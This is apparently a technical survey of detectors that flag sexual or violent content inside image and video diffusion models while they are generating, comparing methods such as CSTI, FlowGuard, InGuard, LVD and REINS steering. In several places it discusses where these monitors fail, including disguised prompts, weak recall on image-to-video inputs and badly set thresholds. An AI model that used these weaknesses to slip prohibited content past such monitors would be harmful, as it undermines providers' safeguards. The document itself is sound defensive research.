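A positive score means the word's vector is closer to a risky reference than to any safe one. The safe references are the vectors for the 100 everyday objects. One experiment uses a vector for nudity as the risky reference, and another uses vectors for blood, horror, weapons and drugs.

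Disguised prompts are harder to score this way because they often spread their meaning over several words that don't look risky alone. To address this, Zhang and colleagues give less weight to the safe references in the heads most sensitive to the risky concept, so that weak signals count for more there.

At each of the 28 denoising steps, the method updates a running average of the vectors and weakens the picture's attention to any word with a positive score. It doesn't stop the run, and the picture may still be unsafe. On 100 sexual prompts, NudeNet detected 54% less nudity with FLUX.1-dev and 62% less with Qwen-Image. The same scores could trigger an alarm that stops the run, but these figures measure suppression, not the share of unsafe runs an alarm would catch.

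### Classifying a rough preview

Another approach converts the unfinished latent into a rough image and then classifies it. Running an output filter early does not work. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing image classifier on previews from step 20 of 50, and the classifier flagged all of them, including the harmless ones.

Their own detector, FlowGuard, is designed for noisy previews. Full decoding at several steps would be slow, so FlowGuard replaces the decoder with a linear formula:

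x̂ₜ = W · zₜ + b

Here zₜ is the noisy latent and x̂ₜ is a preview of 128 by 128 pixels. The researchers choose W and b to minimise the squared difference between this preview and the real decoder's output. The preview's colours are slightly wrong and its details are blurred, but the subject is usually recognisable. Fitting the formula takes as few as 100 pairs of latents and images. The smallest version has 12 parameters, just enough to turn four latent numbers into three colour values.

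Next, a low-pass filter removes fine detail, which at this stage is mostly noise, and an image classifier scores the result. Yang, Pan and colleagues trained this classifier in four stages, starting with nearly finished pictures and moving back to steps 20 to 30. They also penalised it for giving different scores to different steps of the same run. Without the staged training, its F1 peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25, close to the noise levels it had learned from, and fell to 0.67 by step 49. With staged training, its F1 rose steadily from 0.75 to 0.95.

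FlowGuard decodes the noisy latent, so its classifier has to cope with the noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, remove much of it first by computing the predicted clean latent. Their generators predict a velocity, v, which here points from noise towards the clean latent. If s is the fraction of the way from pure noise (0) to the clean latent (1), then

ẑ₀ = zₛ + (1 − s) · v

If the predicted velocity were perfect, this formula would give the finished latent at any step. But the network predicts roughly an average over all the pictures that could still emerge, so early estimates are blurry, though much clearer than the latent. In one nine-step run, the scene was recognisable in the estimate by the third or fourth step, while the latent still looked noisy.

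The detector in *InGuard* reads this estimate without decoding it. It is a standard image classifier with 88.6 million parameters and a new first layer that accepts latents instead of pixels. Because latents differ from photographs, Wang and colleagues first trained it to reproduce the features that an ordinary image network extracts from the same pictures. They then trained it on latents from real generation runs, with separate outputs for pornography, gore and five copyrighted characters.

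The preparatory training helped most when safety examples were scarce. For one generator, it raised the average F1 by 3.55 percentage points with 5,000 safety examples and by 0.82 points with 50,000. Making a latent from an existing picture was 48 to 139 times faster than producing a latent by running the generator.

### Subtracting the unprompted run

The simplest of these detectors uses the two runs of the network, with and without the prompt, that classifier-free guidance already makes at each step. Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), from Li and colleagues, records the activations of one block in both runs and subtracts them:

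Dₜ = Hₜ(c) − Hₜ(∅)

Hₜ(c) contains the activations at step t with the prompt, and Hₜ(∅) contains those without it. Both runs receive the same random noise, so subtracting one set of activations from the other should cancel much of the noise's effect and leave the effect of the prompt.

Dₜ is a grid of positions with C numbers, called channels, at each position. CSTI discards the positions and keeps two statistics for each channel. For channel j and N positions u, these are the mean and the root mean square:

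μⱼ = (1/N) · Σᵤ Dⱼ(u)

ρⱼ = √((1/N) · Σᵤ Dⱼ(u)² + a)

Here a is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The mean shows whether the prompt pushed the channel up or down overall. The root mean square shows how strongly the prompt affected the channel, even when increases in one region cancel decreases in another. At a 5% false-positive rate, recall was 94.5% with both measures, compared with 85.9% with the mean alone and 82.6% with the root mean square alone.

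CSTI takes these statistics at steps 5, 10 and 15 of a 50-step run and joins them into one list:

x = [μ(5), ρ(5), μ(10), ρ(10), μ(15), ρ(15)]

CSTI produces a list of 6C numbers, where C is the number of channels. The middle block of Stable Diffusion v1.5 has 1,280 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, so CSTI reduces three grids with 245,760 numbers in total to a list of 7,680.

The program then standardises each number, using its average and spread in the training examples. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training examples vary most. CSTI keeps 128 of these and rescales them to equal variance, which produces a short vector v. The final score is linear:

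s = w · v + b

Logistic regression chooses w and b so that 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is close to 1 for examples of the prohibited concept and close to 0 for harmless ones. For each combination of generator and concept, Li and colleagues used 144 plain examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones, none of which were disguised prompts.

The threshold comes from another 200 harmless prompts. CSTI compares a new score s with their scores:

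p(s) = (1 + number of harmless scores ≥ s) / (200 + 1)

The rule stops the run if p(s) is at most 0.075, which happens when no more than 14 of the 200 harmless prompts scored s or higher. If a service's harmless requests resemble those 200 prompts, the rule will wrongly stop at most 7.5% of those requests on average. The value p(s) only shows how s ranks against the harmless prompts' scores, not the probability that a request is harmless.

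The published recall figures use a different threshold. Li and colleagues set it after the test, using the test's own 300 harmless prompts, so that at most 15 of them raised a false alarm. This lets readers compare detectors at the same 5% false-positive rate, but a provider has to choose its threshold before seeing the prompts it will screen.

### Where and when the signal is readable

Detection works best in the middle layers. In the image generator SDXL, CSTI's recall for nudity rose from 73.6% at the earliest layer tested to 97.6% at the middle block. In Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, CSTI's recall for violence was 42.4% at the first layer and 95.5% at layer 14. The best layer varies with the generator and the concept, so a provider would have to search for it again with each new model.

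The information is also fairly easy to extract once the right layer is known. Logistic regression reached an average recall of 96.5% for nudity and 92.5% for violence, and outperformed three types of more complex classifier on the same data.

The timing results are less consistent. IGD was most accurate at the beginning and end of the run and least accurate at step 15, as these results for plain prompts show:

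| Step (of 50) | Accuracy | AUC | False-positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.0% | 0.955 | 26.1% |
| 10 | 84.5% | 0.921 | 35.1% |
| 15 | 80.8% | 0.883 | 53.6% |
| 25 | 84.0% | 0.917 | 42.2% |
| 35 | 87.6% | 0.946 | 30.1% |
| 50 | 90.3% | 0.962 | 20.6% |

The AUC also falls, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the dip. Yang and colleagues don't give a reason, but the dip appears to be specific to the noise estimate or their set-up, since other signals become clearer over the same steps. With step 5 alone, CSTI caught 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, an average of 86.8%. The average was 92.2% with step 15 alone and 94.5% with all three steps. FlowGuard and *InGuard* also generally improved as the run progressed.

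One possible explanation is that the noise estimate contains both the random noise in the latent and the effect of the prompt, and the balance between them changes during the run. CSTI's subtraction and *InGuard*'s clean estimate each remove much of the noise, while IGD leaves it in. No experiment has tested this explanation.

IGD can also combine noise estimates from several steps. With estimates from steps 5, 15 and 25, the classifier's accuracy was 90.0%, slightly lower than with step 5 alone. Using every step that Yang and colleagues measured raised accuracy to 97.0%, but by then the picture is finished and an output filter could examine it instead.

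CSTI's results at step 5 look better than a provider could expect in practice. When Li and colleagues used the threshold from the 200 harmless calibration prompts, the false-positive rate on the test prompts was 15.9% for step 5 alone, 13.5% for step 10, 10.4% for step 15, and 4.2% for the three steps combined. The threshold was designed to allow at most 7.5%, so the 15.9% rate suggests that the harmless test prompts differed systematically from the calibration prompts. The scores at step 5 do separate safe from unsafe requests, but the right threshold seems to vary between sets of harmless prompts. Combining the steps gave much more stable results but delayed each decision by ten denoising steps.

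### Does the monitor detect the request or the picture?

A prompt that asks for prohibited content often produces a harmless picture, so it matters whether researchers labelled their examples by prompt or by picture. IGD's training and test examples are labelled by prompt. CSTI's test examples are too, because Li and colleagues want to stop risky requests even when they wouldn't have produced prohibited content. Both methods measure how the generator responds to a request, and their recall figures count a detection as correct even if the picture would have been harmless.

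Wukong, FlowGuard and *InGuard* come closer to predicting the picture. For Wukong, Liu and colleagues ran each prompt with several random seeds and labelled each image separately, so their detector could learn that the same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe images. The FlowGuard and *InGuard* tests also compare the detector's output with the finished picture.

The difference can be large. When Wang and colleagues ran I2P's pornographic prompts through five current models, only 3% to 16% of the images met their fairly strict definition of pornography. CSTI flagged 95% to 100% of the I2P nudity prompts on the five generators that Li and colleagues tested. The two teams mostly used different generators and may have selected different prompts from I2P, but many of the runs CSTI correctly flagged would probably have produced an acceptable image.

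Labelling by prompt can also make a detector look worse than it is. On one collection of disguised prompts, IGD's recall was 93.8% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 36.9% with Z-Image. The prompts had been tuned to older models, and when Wang and colleagues tried them on Z-Image-Turbo, a faster version of Z-Image, only 11% of the pictures were pornographic. Many of IGD's misses on Z-Image may therefore have been runs that produced no pornography. But CSTI flagged 92.9% of the same prompts on Z-Image, so the generator's activations still contained evidence of the request.

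Providers may want a detector that responds to requests, because it can expose a user who keeps trying to generate prohibited content, or one that predicts pictures, because it causes fewer needless refusals.

### What each method needs from the generator

All of these methods depend on the generator's design, and most need new training or new reference data for every model:

| Method | What it reads | What a new generator requires |
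|---|---|---|
| IGD | Predicted noise | A new classifier |
| Wukong | U-Net features and cross-attention weights | A U-Net and a newly trained detector |
| Attention heads | Attention from picture regions to words | New reference vectors |
| FlowGuard | Noisy latent | A small linear decoder |
| *InGuard* | Predicted clean latent | A retrained classifier |
| CSTI | Activations with and without the prompt | A new linear classifier for each concept |

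FlowGuard is the easiest to extend to new generators. Yang, Pan and colleagues trained its classifier on images from five generators and then applied it to four others, fitting only the linear decoder to each new model, which requires no safety labels. The F1 was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the original five and between 0.74 and 0.88 on the new four. Recall fell most, to about 65% on both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, so a shared classifier needs testing on each new model before anyone relies on it.

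IGD flattens the whole noise estimate into a list, so a larger picture produces a longer list, which the classifier can't accept. CSTI averages over positions, so its list has the same length for any picture size.

The move from U-Nets to transformers had a clear effect on the older methods. Li and colleagues ran three detectors on both kinds of generator and measured recall at a 5% false-positive rate, averaged over nudity and violence:

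| Generator | Type | IGD | Wukong | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net | 90.8% | 84.2% | 94.9% |
| SDXL | U-Net | 83.8% | 80.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Transformer | 75.9% | 77.6% | 92.4% |
| Z-Image | Transformer | 79.8% | 76.2% | 95.8% |

The decline may be partly due to the changes Li and colleagues had to make to run rival methods on transformers, and partly due to some disguised prompts no longer working on newer models. CSTI's stability suggests that the relevant information is equally readable in transformers, although CSTI's developers could choose the best layer for each model and had more reason to tune their own method.

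Generators that need only a few steps leave less time for monitoring. Developers often make them by distillation, which trains a model to produce in a few steps what a slower model produces in dozens. In a four-step run, a quarter of the denoising is over before a monitor can act on the first step. CSTI's checks at steps 5, 10 and 15 would have no direct equivalent in such a run. The tests of IGD and CSTI all used 50 steps.

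*InGuard* provides the closest evidence. Its detector checked Z-Image-Turbo after step 4 of 9, three other models after step 5 of 10, and another after step 9 of 20. Its average F1 was 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points below that of a similar classifier on the finished picture. Z-Image-Turbo, which used the fewest steps, had the smallest gap. Short runs therefore don't prevent detection by themselves, but these results don't extend to models that finish in one to four steps.

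CSTI also needs a run of the network without the prompt. Some generators, including FLUX.1-dev, skip that run because they have learned to produce the guided result in a single run at each step. A provider could add an unprompted run at each of the three steps that CSTI reads, or three extra runs per picture. It is unknown whether the difference between the prompted and unprompted runs would still be informative in such a model, because all five generators in the CSTI tests used ordinary guidance. The other methods don't depend on the unprompted run.

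Image generators that are not diffusion models would require the largest changes. Some produce a picture piece by piece, the way a language model produces text, so halfway through, part of the picture is complete and the rest does not exist yet. They have no predicted noise and no rough estimate of the whole picture, so IGD, FlowGuard and *InGuard* would have no input. Such generators still have activations, and often attention between words and picture, so a classifier on those might work, but none of these papers tests this.

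## What changes when the generator makes video?

Stopping a run early saves far more time when the generator makes video. MagicTime, an open-weight model from 2024, took 85.4 seconds per clip in Pang and colleagues' tests, and larger models are much slower. *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wan2.1-14B took 67 seconds per denoising step to make an 81-frame clip. At that speed, a 50-step run takes about 56 minutes, and stopping it after step 10 saves about 45 minutes.

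Video also has many more frames to check. Output filters often sample a few of them and can miss a short event, whereas the unfinished latent covers the whole clip.

### A separate detector for each step

In 2025 Pang and colleagues published Latent Variable Defense (LVD), which classifies rough previews of a clip while the generator is making it. They needed unsafe clips to train it, so they generated 5,607 clips with MagicTime, using prompts that earlier researchers had collected from 4chan and the prompt-sharing site Lexica. They kept 2,112 after removing duplicates and poor-quality clips. They then grouped similar clips and settled on five categories: distorted or weird, terrifying, pornographic, violent or bloody, and political.

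The researchers recruited 600 raters, but 197 failed an attention check. The other 403 each watched 30 clips and sorted any unsafe ones into the categories. Of the 937 clips they consistently judged unsafe, 445 were pornographic and only 39 were political. The largest category was "distorted or weird", with 590, so LVD's overall scores partly measure how well it recognises twisted faces and other oddities that many providers would allow. For two other generators, AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter, the researchers labelled the clips themselves, guided by the participants' ratings.

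LVD has a separate detector for each of the 50 denoising steps, because a preview from step 2 looks very different from one at step 40. At each step, the program computes the predicted clean latent, decodes it into rough frames and passes them to that step's detector. Each detector is a copy of VideoMAE, a general-purpose video network, with new final layers. The researchers trained 50 detectors for each of five categories, or 250 per generator. Training one takes less than ten minutes, so training all 250 takes up to about 42 hours.

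A single detector's verdict is unreliable, so LVD takes a vote. It flags the clip if

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_η ≥ λ · η

The symbols mean the following:

- sᵢ is the verdict at step i, either 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe.
- η (eta) is the number of steps that vote, counting from the start of the run.
- λ (lambda) is the share of votes needed to flag the clip.

Suppose the first five detectors return 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 4 votes. With λ = 0.6, LVD needs 0.6 × 5 = 3 votes to flag the clip, so it does. With λ = 1, it needs all five, so it doesn't flag the clip. If 20 steps vote and λ = 0.6, LVD needs 12 votes, so the program could stop a run as early as step 12 if the first 12 detectors all return 1.

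### How well the vote works

Pang and colleagues tested LVD on equal numbers of harmless and unsafe clips, with between 203 and 307 unsafe ones per generator. They also trained a VideoMAE detector on finished clips, using the same number of training examples. In this table, the first figure is the share of harmless clips the detector passed, and the second is its recall.

| Detector | MagicTime | AnimateDiff | VideoCrafter |
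|---|---|---|---|
| Finished clip | 56% / 98% | 68% / 95% | 65% / 95% |
| Step 1 only | 68% / 95% | 73% / 98% | 54% / 89% |
| Steps 1–3, all must agree | 90% / 91% | 93% / 89% | 87% / 80% |
| Steps 1–5, all must agree | 95% / 87% | 97% / 85% | 93% / 75% |
| Steps 1–10, all must agree | 99% / 84% | 99% / 81% | 95% / 69% |
| Steps 1–20, 12 votes needed | 98% / 99% | 88% / 95% | 87% / 94% |

With 20 steps, LVD's overall accuracy was 99% on MagicTime, 92% on AnimateDiff and 91% on VideoCrafter. The finished-clip detector scored 77%, 82% and 80% respectively. On MagicTime it passed only 56% of harmless clips, while LVD at its best settings passed between 90% and 99%. The researchers chose those settings using the test clips, so the scores are probably slightly too high.

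Disguising the prompts made little difference. Across four sets of disguised prompts on each generator, LVD with 20 steps caught between 91% and 99% of the unsafe clips. It also caught most sexual clips in a smaller test with prompts that named celebrities.

Pang and colleagues describe LVD as needing a tenth of the computation of waiting for the finished clip, because it can stop after step 5 of 50. That figure counts only denoising, but LVD also has to decode five previews and run the detectors on them. If decoding a preview took as long as a denoising step, the saving would be closer to fivefold. The most accurate setting needs 12 votes from the first 20 steps, so it saves between 60% and 76% of the denoising on a clip it flags. LVD saves nothing on harmless clips, since they run to the end and the checks add computation.

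### Why would a detector that sees less do better?

LVD beat a detector with access to the finished clip, which is odd because early previews are blurry and incomplete. The results for step 1 are evidence against one possible explanation, that early previews are easier to classify, perhaps because they show the outline of a scene without distracting detail. A single early detector passed more harmless clips than the finished-clip detector on two generators and fewer on the third, and their averages were nearly equal, at 65% and 63%.

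The large improvement came with voting, which raised the average to 90% by requiring three detectors to agree. This removes false alarms that only one or two detectors raise. On MagicTime, the detector at step 1 wrongly flagged 32% of harmless clips. If three such detectors made independent mistakes, all three would wrongly flag about 3% of harmless clips. They actually flagged 10%, so the detectors share some, but far from all, of their mistakes.

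Stricter voting reduces recall, just as a higher threshold does. The finished-clip detector caught 98% of unsafe MagicTime clips while flagging 44% of harmless ones, which suggests its threshold was too low. Pang and colleagues report its results at only one threshold, so readers can't tell how much a better one would have helped.

But with 20 steps, LVD beat the finished-clip detector in both columns for MagicTime, and changing the threshold alone can't improve both. This version of LVD combines 20 separately trained networks, so a fair comparison would also train 20 detectors on the finished clip and let them vote. Without that test, we can conclude that early previews contain enough information for good detection, but not that finished clips are harder to judge.

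Output filters have also improved since. In *VSG-Safe* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reported an average F1 of 97.62% for a filter on finished videos. The filter lists the people and objects in a clip, records how they relate to each other across frames, and classifies the resulting network of relationships. This helps when, for example, a weapon and the person it threatens never appear in the same frame. Pang and colleagues' finished-clip detector had an F1 of about 81% on MagicTime, calculated from their figures. The two tests used different clips, so the gap is only a rough guide, but the detector LVD was compared with in 2025 was clearly weak by current standards.

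Pang and colleagues also combined LVD with their finished-clip detector, weighting the two equally. The combination was much more accurate than the finished-clip detector alone. With three early votes, it raised accuracy on MagicTime from 77% to 92%. It improved only slightly on LVD alone, with the largest gain, from 83% to 89%, on VideoCrafter with ten votes. With 20 votes, it was no better than LVD alone on any of the three generators and slightly worse on MagicTime. The combination also has to wait for the finished clip, so it loses the saving in computation.

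### When the user supplies the first frame

Many generators can now animate a picture a user provides. The survey *Image-to-Video Diffusion* (2026) treats this as a distinct research field and lists security among the field's remaining problems. A provider can check the picture before generating the video, but the picture doesn't determine what happens in the video. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a picture of hands beside a knife, which can become a cooking video or a self-harm video depending on the prompt.

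To find out whether LVD still works in this setting, Pang and colleagues gave AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter 200 unsafe pictures. They discarded 20 poor or harmless clips per model and ran LVD on the remaining 180. The detectors were the same ones as before, with no retraining on clips made from images. On AnimateDiff, recall depended heavily on the voting rule:

| Steps that vote | All must agree: text input | All must agree: image input | 60% must agree: text input | 60% must agree: image input |
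|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 61% | 97% | 89% |
| 5 | 85% | 48% | 96% | 92% |
| 10 | 81% | 24% | 96% | 86% |
| 20 | 74% | 21% | 95% | 87% |

Strict voting blocks a clip only if every detector flags it. With 20 steps, it caught 74% of unsafe clips made from text but only 21% of those made from images. Nearly all of the loss happened in the first ten steps, by which point recall had fallen to 24%. The early detectors apparently performed worst on image inputs. VideoCrafter was more stable, with recall falling from 66% to 58% under the same rule.

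The failure affects the settings a provider would most likely choose. For text input on AnimateDiff, strict voting gave the best accuracy with 3, 5 or 10 steps, and only a short vote saves much computation. A provider that tuned LVD on text prompts and stopped at step 5 would catch fewer than half of the unsafe clips made from images.

Accepting 60% agreement at step 5 raises recall on image input to 92%, but that rule also flags 28% of harmless clips made from text. With 20 steps, recall is 87% and the false-positive rate on text input is 12%. (The paper reports recall above 95% at this setting in its text, but 87% for AnimateDiff in its table.) The false-positive rate for clips made from images is unknown, because all the harmless clips in the test came from text prompts. Before relying on such a monitor, a provider would need to test it on harmless and prohibited clips made from images.

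### Making previews cheap

LVD decodes every preview with the generator's full decoder, which can be slow. Kwon and colleagues measured about 4 seconds per decode for CogVideoX-5B, roughly as long as one of its denoising steps. Decoding after every step would therefore nearly double the time it takes to generate a clip.

A tiny network with 59,000 parameters replaces the decoder and produces a preview in 19.7 milliseconds, about 200 times faster. It starts from the predicted clean latent. Two layers of filters combine information from neighbouring positions and frames. The network then enlarges the picture eightfold in each direction and converts it to red, green and blue.

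The network is fast mostly because it does less than an ordinary decoder, which expands the latent into many more channels to reconstruct fine texture. This network keeps the original number of channels until the last layer and doesn't restore the full frame rate. CogVideoX compresses time by a factor of four, so the preview has about one frame for every four in the finished clip. The preview looks rougher than the real decoder's output but shows what is in the scene.

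Kwon and colleagues built the previews to catch failed generations, not prohibited content. An existing network scores how well each preview matches the prompt. Scoring adds 19.5 milliseconds, for a total of 39.2 per step. If the score seems likely to end up below a threshold, the program changes the run or starts again with a better prompt. On average, it decided at step 11 of 50 for CogVideoX-5B and step 10 for the small version of Wan2.1.

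The researchers also compared previews from every step with the finished clips for 1,800 prompts. The difference in quality scores fell sharply over the first ten steps and then levelled off. So, at least on these two generators, a lot about the finished clip is visible a fifth of the way through the run.

A safety monitor could run a different classifier on the same previews, but nobody has measured how well that would work. Whether a video matches its prompt depends on the whole scene, while prohibited content may occupy a small area or a brief moment. Kwon and colleagues say their scoring network can't detect subtle problems such as small errors in motion. A violence classifier would have similar trouble if the only sign of harm was a quick movement. It would also need training on rough previews, since the ordinary image classifier in the FlowGuard tests flagged every unfinished picture.

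Previews can also come from activations. *DiffusionBrowser* (Hong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses small decoders to turn the activations of any block, at any step, into a preview in less than a second. The previews are meant to let users abandon a disappointing clip, but a provider could also run a classifier on them.

A monitor can classify the latent directly, without a preview. Khatri and Prabhu (2026), in *Latent Space Probing for Adult Content Detection in Video Generative Models*, did this for CogVideoX, with an F1 of 97.29% and a delay of 4 to 6 milliseconds. But their detector doesn't run until the last denoising step, so blocking a video saves only the final decoding.

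The test also used real videos instead of generated ones, so it doesn't establish that the detector works on a generator's output. All the prohibited clips came from adult websites and all the permitted ones from YouTube, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart.

### Steering the clip instead of stopping it

A provider can also use internal information to change the clip. Pang and colleagues tried this by using LVD to trigger Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the denoising away from unwanted themes. In their examples, weak steering with LVD removed sexual content that medium steering alone left in place.

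In *Pulling The REINS*, Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026) steer the activations themselves. Their method, REINS, relies on safe and unsafe clips having activations that lie in different directions. To find the difference, they generated 500 clips from risky prompts with each model and labelled each finished clip with a safety classifier. They then averaged each clip's activations over all positions and the first half of the denoising steps, which gave one list of numbers per layer.

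They then looked for the direction that best separated the two groups. They use a technique called supervised principal component analysis, but with only two labels the formula reduces to something simple:

δ = (m_safe − m_unsafe) / ‖m_safe − m_unsafe‖

Here m_safe and m_unsafe are the average activations of the safe and unsafe clips, and the division gives δ a length of 1. The experiments use a version that calculates a direction for each step.

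During generation, REINS adds this direction to the activations h at every position in one layer:

h′ = h + k · δ

The constant k sets the strength of the push and ranges from 5 to 410 depending on the generator. REINS then rescales each channel to its original overall size, because a strong push otherwise distorts the colours. It steers only during the first half of the run, when the model determines the content and broad motion of the scene. REINS does not change the generator's weights.

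Activations in deeper layers contained more information about safety, but steering worked best about halfway through the network. Early layers don't yet represent the harmful content clearly, and by the late layers there is too little computation left for steering to take effect. A monitor only reads the activations, so the best layer for steering may not be the best one for detection.

Kundu and colleagues tested REINS on nine open-weight video generators, three of which start from an image. Steering raised the share of clips that a classifier judged safe on every generator and both sets of test prompts. The average rose from 51% to 74% on SafeSora and from 25% to 46% on the harder set, SafeWatch-Bench, where the classifier still judged more than half of the clips unsafe.

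Results varied a lot between generators. On SafeWatch-Bench, the image-to-video version of LTX-Video improved from 6% to 58%, while Wan2.2 improved only from 3% to 18%. These figures depend on a classifier the researchers trained themselves, though a second classifier, trained on different data, showed the same shift towards safety.

Steering also lowered visual quality. An automatic judge compared each steered clip with its unsteered version, where a 50% win rate would mean no difference. On SafeSora, steered clips won 38.9% of comparisons for visual quality and 49.2% for motion. For the three image-to-video generators, the visual win rate was 12% to 20%. REINS steers every run without first checking whether steering is needed, so videos for harmless requests would lose quality too. A monitor that turned steering on only for suspicious runs could avoid most of this loss.

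REINS also outperformed a prompt filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, but the comparison is not very informative because Meta designed that filter to detect attempts to manipulate language models, not requests for violent or sexual videos. On one generator, the share of safe clips was 52% with no defence, 67% with the filter and 72% with REINS. With disguised prompts, the shares were 42%, 61% and 79%. Kundu and colleagues say that the filter's performance collapses on disguised prompts, but its advantage over no defence grew from 15 to 19 percentage points. The advantage of REINS grew more, from 20 to 37 points, even though its direction came from ordinary prompts.

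When Kundu and colleagues calculated a direction from the noisy latent instead of the activations, steering either had no benefit or turned the video into noise and blank colour. This is useful for monitoring because it suggests that safe and unsafe clips are easier to tell apart in the activations, at least with a simple linear method. They don't report recall or false-positive rates, so it's unclear how well a detector based on their activation direction would work.

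A second steering method from 2026 calculates a separate adjustment for every step and layer (*Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*).

### Video that viewers watch as it forms

When a generator streams video in chunks, an internal monitor has to check each chunk before the decoder turns it into frames. Cao, Ding and colleagues built such a monitor for Self-Forcing, a generator that makes each chunk in four denoising steps.

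The monitor reads the activations of block 10 of 30 at the last denoising step. A small network scores them in 1.8 milliseconds, while generating a chunk takes 1.87 seconds. Stopping at that point saves almost no denoising within the chunk, but the monitor can withhold the chunk and end the stream. Viewers of an unsafe stream saw 6.61 harmful frames on average, compared with 46.25 without the monitor, and the monitor interrupted 4.4% of harmless streams. Internal detection can therefore work on a generator with very few steps, though here it used the last step instead of an early one.

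The monitor was trained to respond to the order of events by scoring a harmful chunk higher than the same chunk with its frames shuffled. This made the scores more sensitive to order, but it didn't reliably reduce how many harmful frames viewers saw, and a version that ignored order did just as well. Access to a video model's activations has not yet solved the problem of recognising harm that depends on movement.

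## Does internal monitoring catch more than output filtering?

Only one study of image generators has compared an internal monitor directly with a classifier on the finished pictures, and the classifier did slightly better. Other studies report much larger leads for internal monitors, but only over prompt filters, other internal detectors, or image classifiers judging unfinished pictures.

A fair test would run both detectors on the same generations and label each one by its finished picture, since an output filter should pass a harmless picture whatever the prompt asked for. Both would need the same false-positive rate, because any detector can catch more by flagging more. The output filter would also have to be a good current one with a sensible threshold, since a monitor could easily beat a badly configured filter. OpenAI's moderation service missed more than two thirds of the sexual images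 in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' test, probably because its threshold was too high.

The five main image studies meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Monitor | Source of test labels | Compared with | Same false-positive rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | Prompt | Seven prompt filters | No, but also at the same recall |
| CSTI | Prompt | Three prompt filters and three internal detectors | Yes, 5% |
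| Wukong | Finished picture | Seven prompt filters | No |
| FlowGuard | Finished picture | Three image classifiers on previews from step 20 | No |
| *InGuard* | Finished picture | An image classifier on the finished picture | No |

### The one direct comparison

For each of five current generators, Wang and colleagues trained two versions of the same network. One reads the finished picture, and the other reads the predicted clean latent about halfway through the run. Both learned from the same pool of up to 50,000 labelled generations. With the full pool, the latent version's average F1 was 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points lower. For three of the generators, the errors compare as follows:

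| Generator | Finished picture: recall | Finished picture: false-positive rate | Latent: recall | Latent: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 95.5% | 8.8% | 95.6% | 9.4% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 91.3% | 5.7% | 91.2% | 6.7% |
| InternVL-U | 93.4% | 7.3% | 90.9% | 7.8% |

Recall was practically equal on the first two generators. Each test included more than 4,000 unsafe pictures, so a gap of 0.1 points could easily be chance, but the 2.5-point gap on InternVL-U is unlikely to be. The latent version also raised slightly more false alarms on all five generators.

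The gap was wider with less training data. When trained on 5,000 labelled generations instead of 50,000, the latent version was behind by 0.8 F1 points on Z-Image-Turbo and 2.7 on InternVL-U.

Wang and colleagues started every generation from the same random seed, which probably helped the latent version. All of a generator's runs therefore began with the same noise, in both training and testing, whereas a public service normally draws new noise for each picture. Halfway through a run, the estimate still depends partly on the starting noise, so a detector trained on only one starting point may do worse on others.

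The test also did not use the best available output filter. The labels came from Qwen3.7-Plus, a large vision-language model that examined each finished picture, and a manual check of about 1,000 pictures found its labels more than 98% accurate. A provider could use that model as the output filter, and it would probably outperform both of the smaller networks, though it would cost more per picture.

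Several other monitors learned from a model that examines finished pictures. Wukong's training labels came from GPT-4o-mini and FlowGuard's from Qwen3-VL-32B. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small probe on the predicted clean latent to reproduce the combined scores of NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. A monitor trained this way can nearly match the filter that supplied its labels but is unlikely to do much better.

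Another comparison in *InGuard* looks better for internal methods. It tests the complete system, which combines the latent detector with a prompt classifier and a way of altering risky prompts, against a conventional prompt filter and output filter. With either system, 97% to 99% of requests ended in a refusal or a safe picture. But the complete system refused or changed only 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, while the conventional one did so for 9.3% to 10.6%.

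The latent detector is probably not the reason, since it raised more false alarms than the image classifier on every generator. The prompt rules are a more likely reason, because the conventional system refuses sexual prompts from level 3 up on a scale from 0 to 5, while the internal system refuses them only at level 5 and tries to make the others safe.

### What the larger leads measure

Yang, Pan and colleagues report that FlowGuard's F1 was more than 30% higher than that of existing methods. The image classifiers in that comparison had to judge rough previews from step 20 of 50 without being retrained for the task, so the result doesn't show how well they judge finished pictures. FlowGuard itself scored higher later in the run. Its F1 averaged about 0.89 at step 20 on the five generators it was trained on, and reached about 0.95 near the end in a separate test. People labelled the test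 pictures, so these scores are more trustworthy than scores based on a model's labels.

In their paper's summary, Liu and colleagues describe Wukong's accuracy as comparable to that of image filters. However, they did not compare the two, explaining in an appendix that they considered image filters accurate but slow. They did show that Wukong predicts unsafe pictures better than prompt filters. Its AUC was between 0.88 and 0.95 on three collections of prompts, compared with 0.78 to 0.84 for OpenAI's moderation service, which checked only the text.

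IGD averaged 92.45% accuracy, with 91.0% on plain unsafe prompts and 93.9% on disguised ones. The best of the seven prompt filters averaged 65.0%, but much of that gap comes from badly placed thresholds. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.968 for IGD and 0.920 for the prompt filter GuardT2I. IGD keeps a smaller lead when each detector is set to catch 95% of unsafe prompts. It would then block 16.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 36.0% for GuardT2I and 39.6% for OpenAI's service.

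OpenAI's service did better than IGD on toxic prompts from 4chan, reversing the order. To catch 95% of these prompts, OpenAI's service would block 0.6% of harmless prompts, and IGD would block 28.0%. Earlier researchers had chosen the 4chan prompts partly because an automatic text classifier rated them as toxic, which gives other text classifiers an advantage.

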